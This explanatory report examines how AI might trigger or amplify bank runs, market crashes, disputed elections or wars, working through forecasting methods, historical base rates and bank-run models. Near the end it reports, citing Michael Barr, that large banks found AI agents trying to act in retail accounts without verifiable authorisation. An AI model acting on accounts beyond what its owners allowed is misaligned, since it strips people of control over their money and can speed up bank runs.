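# Could AI cause a financial, electoral or geopolitical shock in the next few years? Forecasts, mechanisms and track record

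## What counts as an institutional shock from AI, and who forecasts one?

An institutional shock is a sudden event that stops a bank, a market, an election or the relations between states from working normally. The textbook case is a bank run, in which many depositors withdraw at once because each expects the others to, and the bank becomes unable to pay within days. A court annulling a national vote, or a government cutting off trade with a rival overnight, would also be a shock. Central banks, risk consultancies, professional forecasters and essayists have all predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) will help cause such events, often within one to five years. Some expect an AI system to start the trouble, while others expect AI only to make it worse. Many give no probability, which makes it hard to judge afterwards who was right.

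### Sudden events and slow change

The British government already sorts risks in roughly this way. The Cabinet Office's National Risk Register covers only "acute" risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The government's separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 "chronic" risks, which gradually erode the economy, national security or the way people live. It includes disinformation and also AI, which it treats as a gradual risk that can make a sudden event more likely or more serious.

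Falling trust in news and the loss of jobs to automation are slow changes in this sense, though they may well do more harm in total than any single shock. Forecasts of shocks are easier to check because a shock has a date. An observer can confirm, for example, whether a bank closed on 4 March. Nobody can name the day people stopped trusting elections, so a prediction about trust needs a measure and a threshold before anyone can check it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that harm can build up through many separate uses and decisions without any one event that makes the whole process apparent.

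Slow change can lead to a shock. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how small disruptions could weaken a society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The same pattern could occur on a smaller scale if years of declining trust were followed by a disputed vote count, though only the disputed count would be an institutional shock.

The definition also leaves out some dramatic events. If AI shares lost half their value while markets stayed open and banks kept making payments, investors would be poorer, but this would not count as an institutional shock because no institution would have stopped working. PreventionWeb's *Financial shock*, an entry in a disaster reference work, defines its subject as an unexpected disturbance that starts in the financial sector and significantly affects an economy. An institutional shock can start in any sector.

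### Trigger, amplifier and background cause

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve through the financial crisis of 2007–09, distinguished the triggers of a crisis, the events that set it off, from the existing vulnerabilities that magnify the damage (*Monitoring the Financial System*, 2013). Losses on subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) were a trigger in 2007. That market was fairly small, and its collapse would have mattered much less if banks had not relied so heavily on borrowed money and short-term funding. Bernanke used the same distinction to explain why the fall in share prices in 2000 and 2001 caused no systemic crisis. Those losses were spread across many holders rather than concentrated in critical parts of the financial system, as the mortgage losses were.

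AI can be the trigger that starts a shock, or an amplifier that makes a shock faster or larger without starting it. It can also be a background cause, which is a looser connection: AI is part of the reason the dangerous situation exists, although no AI system did anything wrong. An AI investment boom is the obvious example.

All three appear in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), a report by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. They warn that people may start a run when they discover flaws in a system that nobody fully understands, which makes AI the trigger. AI can also be an amplifier, because automated trading speeds up reactions and widespread use of similar models (monoculture) leads firms to react alike. As for the background cause, they note in a footnote that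 the high share prices of AI companies could lead to a sharp correction and pose "an additional financial risk". A year later, that risk had become a central official concern. In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that the largest technology firms would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

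An invented example shows why the label matters. Tarn Bank has lent heavily to companies that build data centres for AI. One borrower defaults, and the bank announces a loss. Many of its depositors use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, to keep their savings in the safest place. The agents read the announcement and move a third of the bank's deposits in an afternoon. The regulator closes the bank that evening.

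A year earlier, a forecaster had predicted that AI would cause a bank failure within two years. If "cause" means trigger, the forecaster was wrong, because an ordinary loan default set off the run. If amplifiers count as causes, the forecaster was right as long as Tarn Bank would have survived a slower run. If background causes count, the forecaster was right because the bank would never have made those loans without the AI boom. But by that last definition, AI could also cause the failure of a bank that used no AI software and had no customers who did.

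A better question is how much of the danger AI added. Suppose that after the announcement Tarn Bank had a 60% chance of failing if its depositors moved at human speed, and an 80% chance with the agents. The attributable share, meaning the part of the probability that would disappear without AI, is then 20 of the 80 percentage points. If the data-centre boom is removed as well, most of the other 60 points disappear too. The 60% has to be estimated, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the agents.

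### Four kinds of forecast

People who forecast shocks risk their reputations to very different degrees. They risk the most when they give a probability together with resolution criteria, the written rule that decides whether the event has happened. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is a current example. It reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, the median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 15% by that date. The probability of an institutional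 shock may differ, because this threshold could exclude a discredited election that killed nobody and cost little, and include an industrial accident that disturbed no institution.

Resolution criteria can exclude events that seem to qualify. The same survey asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them. A casual reader would probably have said the prediction had come true, but under the rule forecasters could not claim a success they had not defined in advance.

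Wording can also mislead in the other direction. After the Forecasting Research Institute presented the panel behind these surveys in *Introducing LEAP*, a critic who writes as titotal described an error in how the Institute had framed one question, and the Institute revised its report. Medians also hide much of the variation in the panel's forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of this variation came from disagreement between experts and the rest from the experts' own uncertainty.

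Some predictions lack either a clearly defined outcome or a probability. International Intrigue's *Intrigue's 2026 predictions* gives a 50% likelihood to an item headed "China chip output overtakes the US", but the text beneath refers to "near-parity" in "some key segments", so two fair judges could easily disagree about whether it had happened. State of AI, a yearly review of the field, predicts an emergency diplomatic debate on AI security and tracks it against a threshold, listed as "not yet crossed". Readers can mark that prediction as a hit or a miss, but without a probability they can't judge how much confidence was justified.

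A risk ranking is an ordered list of dangers, usually from a survey or a consultancy, that gives no probabilities. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten. Respondents estimated each risk's "likely impact (severity)", so the list orders dangers by how bad people think they would be, and no event could prove it wrong. Elsewhere, the report gives percentages that are easy to misread as probabilities, such as the 18% of respondents who chose economic confrontation between states as the top risk for 2026. The two-year list also mixes sudden events, such as the bursting of an asset bubble (18th), with slow trends, such as inequality (7th). Consultancies can sound firmer. Eurasia Group's *AI eats its users* predicts that during 2026 several of the biggest AI firms will turn to ways of making money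 that "threaten social and political stability", but it gives no test for "threaten".

Official warnings come from bodies with the power to act on them. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that recent developments "heighten the risk that multiple vulnerabilities crystallise simultaneously". The committee did not say whether the risk rose from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 30%. Other warnings are conditional. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, warned of danger if returns on AI investment disappoint or public trust weakens, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). His warning can be tested only if one of those conditions is met.

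A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and its writers may not think it likely. CFG, a European think tank, explains why it considers each of its AI futures plausible, which is a much weaker claim than a probability. Supervisors often choose scenarios because they are improbable. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, runs exercises with the International Monetary Fund on "less likely, more disruptive" risks, according to the FSB's *Vulnerabilities Assessment*. In bank stress tests, supervisors similarly invent a deep recession and calculate which banks would survive it. A bank that would run out of capital in the exercise has a weakness even if the recession never comes.

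Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely to come true as told. A scenario with five steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before, has only a 17% chance of happening in full. Forecasters can test such a scenario by turning each step into a separate question with a date and a probability.

### Base rates and Brier scores

Most forecasters start from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened. They count it within a reference class, the set of past cases they consider comparable, so two forecasters can both count correctly and get different rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 countries had 30 banking crises over 25 years. That is 30 crises in 1,000 country-years, or 3% per country per year, which gives any one country about a 14% chance of at least one crisis in five years (1 − 0.97⁵). Another forecaster might argue that only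 countries in a lending boom are comparable. If those account for 200 of the country-years and 14 of the crises, the rate is 7% a year and the five-year chance is about 30%.

A lot of argument about forecasts is about the reference class, the set of past events used for comparison. The World Economic Forum's *We shouldn’t be comparing the coronavirus crisis to 2008* (2020) groups 2008 with the crises of 1914, 1866 and 1766, which all grew mainly from weaknesses inside the financial system, and treats the pandemic as an external shock of a kind the system usually absorbs. AI does not fit neatly in either class. A cyberattack on a payment network looks like an external shock, whereas a debt-funded investment boom builds up inside the system. A single base rate for "financial crises caused by AI" therefore makes little sense, and most of the history that forecasters can count predates current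 AI systems.

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. The scorer writes 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, subtracts that from the stated probability and squares the difference, then averages over all the forecasts. Lower is better. For a forecast of 10%:

- The event happens: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81
- The event does not happen: (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01

The first result is a poor score, but it does not show that 10% was a mistake, since one in ten such events should happen. The score becomes informative over many forecasts. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is luck, which no forecaster can reduce. The second is zero when q equals p, so forecasters do best by stating what they actually believe. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives scores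 as of October 2025 of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the AI model GPT-4.5.

Scores distinguish poorly between forecasters when events are rare. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% expects a score of 0.09, and one who always says "never" expects 0.10. A handful of questions cannot reliably separate the two, which is why *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* draws on 38 resolved questions and 169 participants. Loose definitions distort scores even more. A 20% forecast of "a bank failure caused by AI" scores 0.64 on Tarn Bank if the judge counts amplifiers as causes and 0.04 if the judge counts only triggers.

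### Why warnings are hard to mark

"Systemic risks can only be defused if they are first identified," Bernanke said in 2013. A regulator who warns of a crisis hopes to prevent it. Suppose the Bank of England warns about loans to AI companies, banks cut back, and the boom ends without a crisis. The public record then shows a warning and no crisis, as it would if the danger had never existed. This could happen in practice, because the Bank publishes its view of each risk alongside what it is doing to remove or reduce it. Some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute allowed for such reactions in their estimates, expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity.

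However, an unfulfilled warning deserves credit for preventing a shock only if there is evidence that somebody changed course because of it, and that the change interfered with the mechanism it described. If banks kept lending to the same companies on the same terms and no shock followed, the warning was wrong, or at least early.

Conditional forecasts solve part of the problem. The median expert in the same survey expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A forecaster could also give one probability of a crisis if regulators act and another if they do not. Only one of those conditions will occur, so the other forecast can't be scored, but the two probabilities show how much difference the forecaster expects regulators' response to make.

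The word "could" also makes forecasts hard to test. "AI could cause a bank run by 2028" is a fair statement whether the chance is 1% or 60%, and the absence of a run by then would not refute it. The same is true of "may", as in the warning that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes", quoted in the World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing*. A central bank, unlike a consultancy, has a reason to be vague, because announcing a 30% chance of a run on a particular bank would give depositors good cause to start one.

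## How often do banking crises, failed elections and wars between states happen anyway?

Banking crises, failed elections and wars between states happened long before language models existed. Several research groups keep lists of past cases, and each group uses its own criteria for what to include.

If an event has a chance p of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where (1 − p)^n is the chance that it never happens in that time. A risk of 2% a year becomes 5.9% over three years and 9.6% over five. The formula assumes that the chance stays the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. Neither assumption holds well for banking crises or wars.

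### Systemic banking crises

The standard list of banking crises is *Systemic Banking Crises Database* by Laeven and Valencia (2026), economists at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It counts 164 crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. A crisis needs both significant distress in the banking system, such as runs or heavy losses, and a significant government response. The response is significant if the government used at least three of six measures, which include freezing deposits, nationalising major banks and spending at least 3% of GDP on restructuring. Very severe losses are enough on their own, for example if the rescue costs more than 5% of GDP. Laeven and Valencia acknowledge that the thresholds are a matter of judgement.

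The thresholds for a systemic crisis matter a good deal. When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, it held 14.2% of Swiss banking assets. The failure is not on the list because the Swiss National Bank's emergency lending reached 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, below the 5% threshold. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in the same month is not on the list either, though both were institutional shocks. The list also omits the 2010 flash crash in US shares, which brought down no bank. The rate of systemic crises is therefore a minimum for the rate of financial shocks.

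Assuming an average of 170 countries, 164 crises over 56 years works out to a rate of 1.7% per country per year, or about 8% over five years. Assuming 150 or 190 countries instead would only change the yearly rate to 2.0% or 1.5%.

Rich countries have had banking crises at about the world average rate. Laeven and Valencia list 23 crises, four of them borderline, in the 23 countries other than Turkey that had joined the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, by 1973. That works out to 1.8% per country per year. But 17 of the crises began in 2007 or 2008. A forecaster who did the same calculation at the end of 2006 would have found six crises in 37 years, or 0.7% per country per year.

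This clustering also lowers the chance that a crisis begins in at least one rich country in a given year. If crises struck the 23 countries independently, at a rate of 1.8% a year in each, at least one would begin in about 34% of years. Crises began in only six of the 56 years, or 11%.

There is very little data for any single country. The United States has two recorded crises, a borderline one in 1988 and one that began in 2007, so its rate is 3.6% a year, or half that if only the second counts. Canada has none. A rate of zero would imply that a crisis there is impossible, so forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with the event and one without. That gives Canada a rate of 1/58, or 1.7% a year, the same as the world average.

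The choice of years matters as much as the choice of countries. At the long-run rate, there would have been about 18 crises worldwide from 2020 to 2025. Laeven and Valencia found two, in Vietnam and Sri Lanka, both borderline. They attribute the low number to stronger banks and heavy government support during the pandemic.

### Disputed and annulled elections

Researchers disagree more about what counts as a failed election. The longest detailed record is NELDA (National Elections across Democracy and Autocracy). It covers direct national elections from 1945 to 2020, according to the Quality of Government Institute, so it ends before generative AI came into wide use.

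*The Global State of Democracy 2024* (2024), by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, gives a more recent count. It covers 221 national elections in 159 countries between May 2020 and April 2024. A losing party or candidate publicly rejected the results of 19.5% of the elections, 19.5% faced a court challenge, and opposition parties boycotted, or called for a boycott of, 11.3%. A little over a quarter of the elections had a rejection, a court challenge or both.

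A losing party's rejection of the result is a weak sign of a shock, because International IDEA's *Disputed Elections data set* (2024) counts any losing party, however minor. Donald Trump's refusal to accept the 2020 result in the United States ended in the storming of the Capitol, but a fringe party's complaint may disrupt nothing. The data set also records riots after the vote and violence in which civilians died, which are closer to a shock.

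For elections, n in the formula is better read as the number of elections than the number of years. A country that holds two elections in five years has a 35% chance of at least one rejected result (1 − 0.805²). The average country in the data voted about once every three years, which gives a 6.8% chance per year and a 30% chance over five years.

Election disputes are much more common in some countries than in others. Only two of the 43 court challenges, in Czechia and Japan, came from countries that score high for credible elections, while in Africa only 28.6% of elections passed without any dispute. Close results don't explain the disputes, since winners of disputed presidential elections averaged 67.3% of the vote, against 63.4% in undisputed ones. International IDEA concludes that disputes more likely reflect real problems with credibility. Rigging could explain both the disputes and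 the winners' larger vote shares. A country's record of running elections is therefore a better guide to its reference class than how close the polls are.

Annulments are much rarer. *La anulación jurisdiccional de elecciones presidenciales en la experiencia comparada* (Barredo Artiguez, 2025) analyses six presidential elections that courts annulled: Ukraine in 2004, the Maldives in 2013, Austria in 2016, Kenya in 2017, Malawi in 2020 and Romania in 2024. Six in 21 years means a 29% chance each year that a court somewhere annuls a presidential election, and an 81% chance over five years.

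The chance per election is harder to estimate. The National Elections Database holds 1,409 presidential elections from 1789 to 2023, or six a year, but that average doesn't reflect the current rate because so few countries elected presidents in the nineteenth century. Assuming 20 a year since 2004, courts annulled 1.4% of them. Barredo Artiguez describes these six court rulings as the only general annulments, but Thailand's Constitutional Court voided parliamentary elections in 2006 and 2014, and soldiers threw out results in Myanmar in 2021 and Gabon in 2023. Counting all such cases gives a total roughly three times as high.

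### Wars between states

Correlates of War, a long-running academic project, counts a conflict between states as a war when fighting kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months. The current edition of its dataset, *COW War Data, 1816* (2010), lists 95 such wars from 1816 to 2007, an average of about one every two years. Because several wars began in some years, the chance of at least one new war in a given year is lower, at about 39% if wars start independently (1 − e^−0.495).

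*A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) applied the project's own rules to the list and found that more than 30% of the wars needed a correction to at least one key entry, such as who started the war or whether it happened at all. *A deeper look at interstate war data* (2016), by the same researchers, extended the corrected list to 2013.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) is up to date and uses a lower threshold of 25 battle deaths in a calendar year. It counts two conflicts between states in 2023 and eight in 2025, the most since its series began in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). These are still a small share of all armed conflicts. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counts 65 conflicts in 35 countries in 2025, so the other 57 had a state on only one side. Thirteen of the 65 reached 1,000 battle deaths.

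OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) lists the eight conflicts. They range from Russia's war in Ukraine to border fighting between Thailand and Cambodia, and include American and British action against Yemen's Houthis, which many people would not call a war between states. Thirteen states took part, nearly 7% of the world's total. Two years earlier, there were two conflicts and the share was about 2%. Neither percentage describes an average state's risk, because the same few states keep reappearing. Israel was in three of the eight conflicts and Pakistan in two.

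These figures also count all active conflicts, so the 2025 figure includes the war in Ukraine, which began earlier. Forecasting sudden outbreaks requires a narrower count of new conflicts. Our World in Data, which republishes the UCDP figures, treats a conflict as new only in the year it first began, not when it flares up again.

There are often almost no past wars between two specific rivals from which to estimate a rate. American and Chinese troops last fought each other in the Korean War, which ended in 1953. Applying Laplace's rule to the 72 peaceful years since then gives a 1.4% chance of war per year. Starting the count in 1950 instead of 1954 includes the outbreak of that war and nearly doubles the estimate, to 2.6%.

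The table shows that as the reference class narrows from the whole world to one country, the chance of an event falls and less data supports the estimate.

| Event | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking crisis begins somewhere in the world | 66% | 96% | over 99% |
| Banking crisis begins in at least one of 23 rich countries | 11% | 29% | 43% |
| Banking crisis in an average country | 1.7% | 5% | 8% |
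| Banking crisis in an average rich country | 1.8% | 5% | 9% |
| Banking crisis in the United States, counting 1988 | 3.6% | 10% | 17% |
| Court annuls a presidential election somewhere | 29% | 64% | 81% |
| Loser rejects a national election in an average country | 6.8% | 19% | 30% |
| New war between states somewhere | 39% | 77% | 92% |
| War between the United States and China | 1.4% | 4% | 7% |

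The prediction "There will be a banking crisis within five years" is almost certain to come true if it means anywhere in the world, but very unlikely to if it means the speaker's own country.

### From a base rate to a forecast about AI

An average rich country has a 1.8% yearly chance of a banking crisis. If AI made a crisis one and a half times as likely, the yearly chance would rise to 2.7%, and the chance over five years would rise from 8.7% to 12.8%. The share attributable to AI would be about 4 of the 13 percentage points, or roughly a third. This share is statistical, so if a crisis happened, nobody could say whether it would have happened without AI.

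The weak point is the multiplier of 1.5, which isn't taken from any dataset. It has to be based on evidence about mechanisms, such as how much faster depositors withdraw money when software does it for them. With a multiplier of 1.1, the share attributable to AI falls to less than one percentage point, and with a multiplier of 2, it is about half of a 17% chance.

Converting a bold prediction into a yearly rate is a useful check on it. For example, a 30% chance that AI causes a banking crisis in a given rich country within five years, added to the ordinary risk, gives a total of nearly 39%. That requires a yearly rate of 9.3%, five times the historical one. The prediction may be right, but few people who make such predictions seem to have a fivefold increase in mind.

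Five years of data would reveal an effect of AI on banking crises only if the effect were large. A crisis in one named rich country would not prove that AI had an effect, since the country had a 9% chance of a crisis anyway. Pooling all 23 rich countries helps a little. At the historical rate, they would have about two crises in five years, with about a 6% chance of five or more and a 2% chance of six or more. By the usual 5% standard, it would therefore take six crises to look abnormal. AI would have to make crises nearly four times as frequent to give an 80% chance of seeing at least six.

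At the historical rate, about 15 banking crises would occur worldwide in five years. A count of 22 would look abnormal, and an increase to about 1.8 times the historical rate would probably be detectable. Even this overstates how easily an increase could be detected, because the calculation treats crises as independent. A single wave like that of 2008 would exceed both thresholds without AI, and a lull like that of 2020–25 could hide a doubling of the rate.

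A rise in disputed elections is easier to detect because there are so many of them. If the normal rate of rejected results were known to be 19.5%, five years of elections would probably be enough to detect a rise to about 26%. The rise could still have a cause other than AI, such as losing candidates copying one another.

### Why the three risks are not independent

Wars damage banks, banking crises bring down governments, and contested governments sometimes start conflicts abroad. Ukraine's banking crisis, which cost the state 13.9% of GDP, began in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea. These events also share causes. Laeven and Valencia trace several recent banking crises to the fall in oil prices that began in late 2014, and such a shock also strains government budgets and ruling parties. AI could be another shared cause, so a forecaster who raises the probability of one of these events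 because AI is advancing quickly probably has reason to raise the others.

The table below illustrates the effect with an invented country that, over five years, has a 10% chance of a banking crisis, a 30% chance of a disputed election and a 10% chance of armed conflict with another state. In the first column, the three events are independent. In the second, there is a 20% chance that the period is strained, and the chances of the three events are then 30%, 70% and 30%. If the period is not strained, they are 5%, 20% and 5%. The average chance of each event is the same in both columns.

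| Number of shocks in five years | Independent | Shared strain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 60.7% |
| Exactly one | 36.9% | 29.9% |
| Exactly two | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| All three | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The shared strain makes all three shocks more than four times as likely to happen together, but it also makes a period with no shocks more likely, because the shocks tend to fall in the same periods. Multiplying the three separate probabilities therefore understates the chance of all three happening together. Adding them gives 50%, which overstates the chance of at least one shock. That chance is 43% in the first column and 39% in the second.

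### Do base rates apply to a new technology?

Critics of this approach argue that a base rate is informative only while the process that produces the events stays much the same, and AI may change that process. Almost none of the 164 banking crises happened in a country where software agents could move deposits, and none of the 95 wars involved commanders who had a language model. On this view, AI has no valid reference class, and a figure such as 1.8% precisely measures the wrong thing. The 2008 crisis supports the critics. A forecaster in 2006 who used the yearly rate of 0.7% would have put the chance of a crisis in any one rich country over the next five years at 3.5%, but 17 of the 23 had one within two years. The base rate failed because of a build-up of debt that the average concealed, without any change as new as AI.

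Defenders reply that AI's novelty widens the range of plausible answers but doesn't show whether the central estimate should be higher or lower. Not knowing how AI affects banks is no more a reason to choose 30% than 3%. AI might even lower the risk, for instance by helping supervisors find weak banks earlier. Defenders can add that the institutions at risk are old, and that their record already covers periods of technological change. Banks have adopted new technology throughout the decades since 1970, in which waves of banking crises followed foreign debt in Latin America, the break-up of the Soviet Union, the Asian crisis and the collapse of 2008. The record of wars spans the introduction of the telegraph, aircraft and nuclear weapons. But many scholars believe nuclear weapons did change how often great powers fight, so that example also counts against the defenders.

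The defenders are mostly right, but great uncertainty about AI can justify a higher forecast even without evidence that AI is harmful on balance, because a small probability has more room to rise than to fall. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to halve or to double the 1.8% yearly risk. The five-year chance is then either 4.4% or 16.8%, which averages to 10.6%, slightly above the 8.7% without AI. If the forecaster instead thinks AI is equally likely to divide the yearly risk by five or multiply it by five, the average rises to almost 20%. That higher forecast is justified only if a fivefold increase is a serious possibility, which the forecaster has to argue from the mechanism.

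## Could AI trading and AI-managed deposits cause a crash or a bank run?

A bank can fail because its depositors expect it to fail, even if all its loans are good. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how in 1983, with a model that researchers still start from. The effect of AI agents on bank runs depends on which parts of that model they change.

### The bank-run model

In an example with invented numbers, a bank has 100 depositors who have each put in $1. It keeps $20 in cash and lends out $80. The loans return $1.20 per dollar after a year, but the bank gets only 80 cents per dollar if it has to sell them early. Any depositor can withdraw $1 at any time, first come, first served. Those who wait share whatever the loans bring in.

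In an ordinary year, 20 people need their money early. The bank pays them in cash, and the other 80 share $96, or $1.20 each. Waiting pays better than withdrawing, so nobody else withdraws. Suppose instead that 60 people withdraw. The bank needs $40 more than it has in cash, so it sells $50 of its loans to raise the money. The remaining $30 of loans return $36, which gives the 40 people who waited 90 cents each, less than the $1 paid to each person who withdrew.

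The tipping point is 52 withdrawals, at which those who wait get exactly $1. If depositors expect fewer, they do better to stay, and the bank survives. If they expect more, they do better to leave, and their withdrawals cause the run they feared, even though the bank's loans are just as good. Deposit insurance prevents the run because insured depositors get their dollar back whatever the others do.

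### Agents that move deposits in seconds

Everyone in this model decides at once, so speed plays no role. Speed matters in practice because a bank with a few days to raise money can look for buyers or borrow from the central bank against its loans, while a bank with an hour may have to take whatever price it can get. The table compares the original sale price of 80 cents with a rushed price of 60 cents.

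| Depositors who withdraw | Each remaining depositor gets, at 80 cents | Each remaining depositor gets, at 60 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| 40 | $1.10 | $0.93 |
| 60 | $0.90 | $0.40 |
| 80 | $0.30 | nothing |

At the rushed price, the tipping point falls from 52 withdrawals to 36, even though the bank's loans are the same.

Agents would also reduce depositors' inertia. Suppose that 50 of the 100 depositors never check on their bank, so at most 50 can leave. At the 80-cent price, 50 withdrawals is just short of the tipping point, so the bank can survive any rumour. If ten of the inattentive depositors hand their savings to an agent, 60 can leave, and a run becomes possible.

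Better information would not necessarily prevent a run. An AI agent might correctly work out that a bank's loans are sound and still withdraw because it expects other agents to withdraw. An agent managing insured savings, however, has little reason to leave a weak bank. It may still move the savings to earn more interest elsewhere, which would take funding from the bank without any panic.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

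The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, the fastest large bank run on record at the time, involved no AI agents. On 8 March, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of bonds. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), citing the Federal Reserve's review, reports that depositors asked for more than $40 billion the next day. That was about a quarter of the bank's deposits. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion on the morning of 10 March, and regulators closed it that day. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost about $17 billion in deposits over ten days before it failed in 2008.

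More than 90% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were uninsured. Many of its customers were technology start-ups advised by the same venture capital funds, so they heard the same warnings at the same time. The bank also struggled to get its bonds to the Federal Reserve quickly enough to borrow against them, a problem represented by the rushed price in the example above. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Ruaño and Rajan, 2026) simulates the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic with language models as depositors, and suggests developing the method into a measure of how closely connected a bank's depositors are.

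Silicon Valley Bank's depositors acted together very quickly without AI, which weakens the argument that AI agents would add much danger. Agents might have emptied the bank in an hour instead of two days, but it failed anyway, so almost none of the failure would have been attributable to them. Households react more slowly than start-ups, so agents could speed them up more, but most household deposits are insured. Agents would make the most difference at a bank whose depositors are uninsured and inattentive, such as a regional bank that serves thousands of unconnected small businesses.

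Agents also need access to deposits before they can move them. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that an agent will sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon. Inertia is less reassuring than the technical hurdles, because overcoming it is one of the main reasons to use an agent.

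### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated selling has already caused a crash. On 6 May 2010, with US share prices already falling, an investment firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set it to keep pace with trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Share indices already down about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes. As automated traders withdrew, a few shares sold for a penny.

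At 2:45 p.m., the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and by about 3 p.m. most shares were trading near their earlier prices again. The Dow Jones index had been down about 9% at its lowest and closed down 3.2%. Investigators and academics still disagree about how much the algorithm contributed to the fall.

Share prices could recover because the companies were unharmed and other investors could see that the shares were cheap. A bank that has sold its loans at a loss and closed can't reopen within minutes. An AI-driven crash in share prices is therefore more likely to end quickly than an AI-driven bank run, unless borrowers have to sell shares during the fall to repay their lenders. Recovery also depends on some traders disagreeing with the sellers.

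### The monoculture argument

Gary Gensler, who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, doubted that such disagreement would survive. In an October 2023 interview with the Financial Times, Gensler called it "nearly unavoidable" that AI would set off a financial crisis within a decade unless regulators acted. The concern was monoculture, and the argument runs as follows:

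1. The best models cost so much to train that a few companies supply nearly everyone.
2. Banks, funds and depositors come to rely on those models for decisions about money.
3. The models share much of their training data, so they draw similar conclusions from the same news.
4. When bad news arrives, they try to sell the same assets or leave the same bank, and few buyers remain.
5. The resulting fall in prices is more bad news, which leads to more selling before people can intervene.

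Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, made a similar case in February 2025, warning that agents told to maximise profit may converge on the same strategies, according to RegReport's *Fed top supervisor urges approach of ‘agility, flexibility’ by regulators* (2025). Barr, now a Fed governor, extended the argument to deposits in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said agents might detect a difference in interest rates or a sign of strain at a bank and move customers' money automatically, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He also said that large banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation.

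Barr also acknowledged that traders do not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, so the second step has mostly not happened. Older kinds of machine learning appear to be more common. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms based on machine learning account for 60 to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. But trading firms typically build these systems themselves and keep them secret from competitors, so they fit the monoculture argument less well than a chatbot that many firms rent from the same supplier.

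Official concern is growing faster than the evidence. About 87% of respondents named AI as a major risk in a survey in the Fed's financial stability report, which ranked risks rather than forecasting them, according to Now Finance's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026).

Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption* (2026), a European Central Bank (ECB) study published on 18 November, examines AI suppliers using surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and recent research. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study's main finding is that a shared supplier can expose firms to the same risks even if they use AI for different tasks, such as credit scoring and fraud detection. About 20% of EU businesses used at least one AI technology in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points from a year earlier. That figure covers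 all kinds of businesses, most of which do not trade on financial markets or hold deposits.

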